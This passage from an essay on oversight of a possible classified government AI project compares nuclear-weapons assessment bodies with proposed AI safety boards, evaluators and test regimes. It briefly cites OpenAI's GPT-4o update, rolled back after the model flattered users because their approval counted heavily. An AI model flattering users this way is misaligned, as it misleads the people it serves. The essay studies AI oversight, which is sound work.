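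Defenders of a government project can also fairly point out that the alternative is a company with launch dates, customers and investors. The GPT-4o update went wrong largely because users' approval counted for so much, and a project with no customers would not have that problem. If it had a comfortable lead, it could also delay a model for three months, which might ruin a company. But its leaders would delay only if they believed in the lead, and their evidence for it would come from intelligence reports.

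A more general objection is that the historical cases are a biased sample. Inquiries investigate disasters, while a secret safety assessment that turns out to be right may never become public. The Manhattan Project's check on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere is well known mainly because the question was so alarming. Routine intelligence work looks much better than the famous failures. Researchers checked more than a thousand forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them very accurate.

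Nobody has counted how often caveats went missing in both intelligence failures and successes, so we can't use the historical cases to estimate how often a classified AI project would misjudge a model, or whether it would do so more often than a company. A high rate of lost caveats among the failures would suggest that losing them was dangerous only if the rate was lower among the successes. If caveats went missing in eight out of ten cases of each kind, their loss wouldn't explain the failures.

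The historical cases are better evidence of how such a mistake can happen than of how often it does. We know that Dayan relied on a system that was switched off, and that would be true however many correct assessments Israel had made that year. The pass-rate calculation needs no historical cases, only an estimate of how often unsafe models pass, which a project could partly measure by planting faults.

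The objection also applies to the GPT-4o episode, which OpenAI wrote about because something had gone wrong. But that episode ended quickly. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, users' feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear by Sunday, and the rollback began on Monday. A secret project would have fewer users, and most of them would work for the government that had approved the model, so a similar mistake could last much longer. But releasing a model to the public would be a terrible way to find out whether it is dangerous enough to justify the secrecy.

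## Ways to build independent safety assessment into a classified project

A secret project could catch a mistake like the GPT-4o update before it did harm if competent people with clearance were assigned to look for such mistakes. But they would work alongside people who wanted the model, and usually for the same government. An independent assessor is a body that judges a project's safety without the project's leaders controlling its staff, budget or access.

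### What independence requires

An independent assessor's effectiveness depends largely on who appoints and pays it, what it may see, whom it may tell, and whether it can stop work. Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. Israel's defence minister in 1973 had plenty of authority, but he did not know that the listening system was off. In 2023 the Israeli army's devil's advocate could write to senior officials, but none of them had to answer. The president never saw the CIA director's warning that the Vietnam list was one-sided, because Rostow removed it.

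An assessor of AI models would need to choose and run its own tests. If it only read the project's results, it could not tell how many failed runs the team had left out.

The power to stop work is of little use to an assessor who cannot keep up with the project. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar point about a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose an assessor's only team needs six weeks for each model and the project finishes a new one every month. The team can examine eight or nine models a year, and the other three or four will go ahead unexamined because time ran out.

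### Rival laboratories and the nuclear stockpile

The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, so it needed another way to know whether its weapons were still safe and working. President Bill Clinton ordered a yearly assessment in 1995, and Congress later wrote it into law. Two laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design the nuclear explosives, and a third, Sandia, designs most of the other parts. All three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) describes a cycle of about 14 months that ends with separate reports on the weapons from the three laboratory directors and the head of the military's Strategic Command. Each of them must also state whether a nuclear test is needed to resolve a doubt.

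Los Alamos and Livermore compare the margin for each critical feature of a weapon with the uncertainty in calculating that margin. Suppose a part must deliver 100 units of energy, the calculations predict 130, and the prediction could be off by 15. The margin of 30 is twice the uncertainty. If the prediction could be off by 40, the same margin would be no comfort. (The 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere gave a margin, the safety factor of 1.6, but did not put a number on how far off it might be.)

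The reports have unusual legal protection. The current law, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, requires the Secretaries of Energy and Defense to send them to the president "without change", though they may add comments. Rostow could not lawfully have removed a caveat under this rule. If the president does not pass the reports to Congress by 15 March, the laboratory directors and the commander must brief the defence committees themselves. But the law protects only the finished reports. Staff circulate three to five drafts of the underlying technical reports, and NNSA officials comment on them, so an awkward sentence could disappear before the protection applies.

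Each director must also appoint a red team with experts from the other two laboratories. GAO found that red team members could interview anyone without warning management, and that some were retired, which officials thought made them more independent. But the red teams had no separate budgets and could not run experiments. They also report to the director whose laboratory they criticize, and that director writes the summary of their findings sent to Washington.

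The rivalry between the two design laboratories probably does more. They use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves. Since 2008, each director has been able to ask a team at the other laboratory to assess a weapon with its own methods, much as Ord proposed a second team for the atmosphere calculation. If the results are similar, both laboratories have more reason to trust them, and if not, they try to find out why.

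The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) gives examples of how outsiders helped. A reviewer from Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found a mathematical error in a safety signal for a weapon's firing system. Sandia's own reviews had missed it, and the Air Force made changes. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. The review committee judged the system "healthy and robust" on the whole, but it also heard of cases in which the Air Force or Navy had not acted on reviewers' advice, perhaps because of cost. Nobody can say how often the yearly assessments are right, because checking them would require detonating the weapons.

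In 1996 and 1997, two separate teams began the most thorough kind of review, a multi-year effort to re-examine one warhead, the W76, starting from its design and test history. The laboratories then replaced this method with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. The law still allows NNSA to set up separate teams that do their own calculations and experiments, but does not require it to.

Rivalry between laboratories can also do harm. In a later contest to design a replacement warhead, each laboratory criticized the other's design in front of the officials who would choose between them. Both designs improved, but the National Academies found that the contest left "deep resentments". Reviews for a director's private use have caused less trouble, partly because no funding depends on them.

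An AI project that merged the leading companies would lose its natural rivals. It could still keep two testing teams that used different graders and methods, and forbid them to share findings until both had finished. It could not copy the 14-month timetable of warhead assessments, because a warhead stays in service for decades and an AI model might be obsolete before such an assessment ended.

### JASON and its sponsors

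JASON is a group of scientists, mostly university professors with security clearances, who have advised the US government since 1960. They meet each summer, and agencies pay them to study particular questions. JASON chooses its own members, and most of them have permanent jobs elsewhere, so a sponsor who dislikes a report cannot easily end anyone's career.

JASON's advice has mattered. In 1995 a JASON study concluded that the United States could stay confident in its existing weapons without test explosions, shortly before Clinton endorsed a complete test ban. In 2006, after reviewing the design laboratories' research on ageing plutonium, JASON reported that the plutonium cores of most weapon types should last at least a century.

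Sponsors can, however, end an advisory group's funding. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its contract with JASON after the group refused to admit members the agency had picked, and another Pentagon office took over. In 2019 the Pentagon let the contract lapse, and NNSA stepped in. JASON survived both times because several agencies had classified problems for it to study and could fund the work. A group reviewing a classified AI project might not have that protection, because the project might be the only possible customer for a study of its own models.

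### The Safety Board and the fight over access

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's (DOE's) nuclear weapons sites, including Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The president appoints up to five experts to the Board, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Board has no say over weapon design and cannot stop work. It investigates and makes recommendations, which the Energy Secretary must answer but may reject. The law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary for the job.

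In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which replaced its manual for dealing with the Board, first written with the Board's help in 1996. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) reports that the department said the manual had blurred the difference between its own responsibility, as owner and regulator of the sites, and the Board's role as an adviser. It also reports that the Board's chairman said the order exempted on-site workers from the Board's oversight and improperly limited the Board's access to information, people and buildings. A DNFSB staff analysis (2018) estimated that the order could limit oversight to 29% of the department's defence nuclear facilities.

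The argument was partly about timing. DOE said it shared information from internal deliberations once it had reached a position. But an adviser who sees a safety rule only after the decision has to persuade officials to reverse themselves, which is much harder than persuading them to reconsider a draft.

Congress sided with the Board in December 2019, amending the law to confirm the Board's access and to make clear that workers' safety was part of its job. GAO found that some restrictions in Order 140.1 had no basis even in the original law. The department issued a milder order in June 2020 and signed an agreement with the Board in 2022.

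The dispute resumed on 10 March 2026, when two senior department officials told site managers not to give the Board drafts of safety standards or "executive deliberative information", and to withhold anything they believed might be outside its authority until headquarters had decided. In their memorandum, attached to an April letter from the DNFSB (2026), the officials said that site staff had complained of the Board overreaching and that the department had to protect the president's privileges. The Board replied that Congress had already settled most of this in 2019. Its argument about drafts is the stronger one, because the amended law forbids it to publish deliberative information it receives, and that ban would make little sense if the Board were not entitled to any.

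In July the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, and that its problems with access were the worst in the Board's history. The Board could not finish reviewing the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex, where a stray current could be very dangerous, because NNSA had paused its cooperation while it considered whether the subject was within the Board's authority. By then the Board had only one member, after its acting chair left (Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB plans to remain active safety monitor, it stresses in DOE letter*). Some department officials cited the lack of a quorum as a reason not to respond. In November *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still lacked full access to the nuclear site in Nevada.

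So an assessor with a strong law behind it can win a dispute in Congress and still lose much of what it won, because officials stop inviting it to meetings and presidents leave its seats empty. We know this happened only because the Board can write to Congress and publish its letters, whereas a red team that lost access to the same meetings could complain only to its director.

### A board that could refuse permission

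Hastings-Woodhouse models her proposed board for a government AI project on the Safety Board but would give it a power the Safety Board lacks. Congress would authorize the board, made up of civilian technical experts, to approve or refuse the training of larger models and their use inside the project. The technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured and evidence-backed argument that the next step was safe, before and after the main stage of training, before internal use, and whenever a model was about to get new permissions. A supermajority of the board would have to agree.

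This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. On Iraq, and on Egypt in 1973, doubters had to prove the accepted view wrong. She concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at some point. Leaders afraid of China would be tempted to accept an incomplete case instead of pausing.

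A board that must give permission is also harder to weaken by leaving seats empty than one that only gives advice. If approval took four votes out of five, a board with two empty seats could approve nothing, and a president who wanted quick approval would have to fill seats. The president could choose people who were sure to vote yes, but the Senate would have to confirm them. Congress would undo this advantage if it let work go ahead whenever the board failed to vote in time.

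Her other proposals cover how the board would learn of problems. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Anyone on a technical team could halt a training run, but keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people. She admits that a saboteur could abuse this, but thinks requiring senior approval would limit the damage. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, as staff can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. A representative could argue their case to keep them anonymous. But in a team of six working on one secret model, colleagues could probably guess who had objected.

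An internal audit team would check whether the project followed its own rules and whether those rules worked. A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no say in whether to proceed. The separation makes sense because people who must choose between a delay and a risk have a reason to see the risk as small. But both teams would sit inside the project, and she acknowledges that there are no established methods for estimating this risk, so the monitors could easily skew their estimates without noticing.

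### Research centres and embedded evaluators

A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) is more modest. Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA both help set the standard for classified hacking tests and decide which models meet it. Under the proposal, the Pentagon would hire federally funded research and development centres to do the testing. These are nonprofit or university-run institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that already do secret work for the government. A centre would test the model in isolation, keep full logs, and report whether the model exceeded the threshold or the result was undetermined, but the NSA's director would still decide whether the model met the standard.

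The "undetermined" option is a good idea because a tester limited to pass or fail may have to present a test as reassuring even though it could not have found anything. Full logs would make it harder to hide repeated runs. The proposal's estimated cost is roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, which is very little compared with the trillions Aschenbrenner expected a national project to spend.

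The Federation of American Scientists argues that the centres would have no stake in the outcome, because their contracts restrict outside work and AI companies could not pay them. This argument is persuasive when a company built the model. But all four centres it names are funded by agencies that the order puts in charge of the tests. If the government built the model, the centres' sponsors would be the developer or agencies that work closely with it, and the contract restrictions would leave the centres with few other customers.

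In unclassified work, AI companies have recently tried another arrangement, embedding evaluators from outside groups. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with four outside groups, which can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. In a classified project, the power to redact would cover nearly everything in such reports. The closest substitute for publication would be to give evaluators the right to send unedited reports to particular members of Congress.

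### Experts who depend on the same sponsor

| Design | Failure it could prevent | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratories | A wrong method that nobody checks, as with graphite in wartime Germany | Pressure from the agency that funds both |
| Red teams | Doubts that never leave the working level | A director who plays down their findings |
| Reports sent without change | Caveats lost on the way up | Softening in earlier drafts |
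| JASON | Assumptions that insiders share | Questions that no sponsor asks |
| Safety Board | Hazards that site staff do not recognize, as at Oak Ridge | Officials who withhold access |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Warnings that nobody has to answer | Members chosen because they will agree |
| Research centres testing for the NSA | One agency setting and marking the same test | Dependence on the agencies that pay |
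| Embedded evaluators | Developers who disclose only good results | Redaction and delay |

Most of these designs rely on adding more experts, which does much less against subtle pressure than against honest error. Suppose two independent teams each overlook a dangerous fault 20% of the time, so both miss it 4% of the time. Suppose also that for one model in ten, everyone knows the sponsor badly needs the model to pass, and both teams talk themselves out of reporting what they see. The chance that neither reports the fault rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 13.6%. A third team would reduce this only to about 10.7%, because it would yield to the pressure on the same models.

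Security clearances make the dependence worse. The law on the Safety Board sensibly lets the Energy Secretary deny access to anyone who lacks a clearance or does not need the information. But the executive branch grants clearances and can revoke them, as Gabbard did in 2025. An expert whose whole career is in secret work could lose that career along with the clearance.

Congress could reduce this pressure by paying the assessors from a separate budget, giving them fixed terms, and letting them appeal to someone outside the executive branch before losing a clearance. It could also favour people with other jobs to return to, as JASON does. None of this would help if the assessors wanted the project to beat China, as many applicants presumably would.

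An outside body might be able to measure the pressure on assessors by having researchers plant hidden faults in some models that the leadership badly wanted and some that nobody cared about. If assessors reported far fewer of the faults in the models the leaders wanted, the cause would probably be something other than technical difficulty. However, leaders might resent the delay to an important model.

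### Leaks, delay and scarce expertise

Every assessor is one more person who could betray the project. Adding 20 assessors to a project with 400 researchers would increase the number of possible spies by only 5%. But good assessors need access to multiple compartments, so one disloyal assessor could give away more than an ordinary engineer could. The project could limit the damage by making assessors work on site and letting them run tests on a model without being able to copy its weights. They would still learn how the project had trained it.

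How much assessments delay a project depends heavily on when the assessors start. If they needed three weeks at each of four checkpoints and everyone else waited, they would add 12 weeks to every model. Embedding them with the developers from the beginning could save much of that time, but assessors who share an office with developers for months may become reluctant to embarrass them. The National Academies found that the weapons laboratories each take part in about 800 reviews a year, and warned that preparing for outside boards takes time from research. A few thorough assessments of the riskiest steps would probably be more useful than hundreds of routine ones.

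Expertise may be the hardest thing to find. Strategic Command's advisers on the nuclear stockpile are mostly retired weapons scientists and officers, who understand the work and no longer need promotion. AI is too young a field to have many people like that. Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit from CAISI and from nonprofits such as METR, but notes that people who know both AI and auditing are rare. A government project would also want many of the same people to build its models. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, a single government assessor could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. That may be right when companies build the models, but if the government built them, a government assessor would again be judging its own employer.
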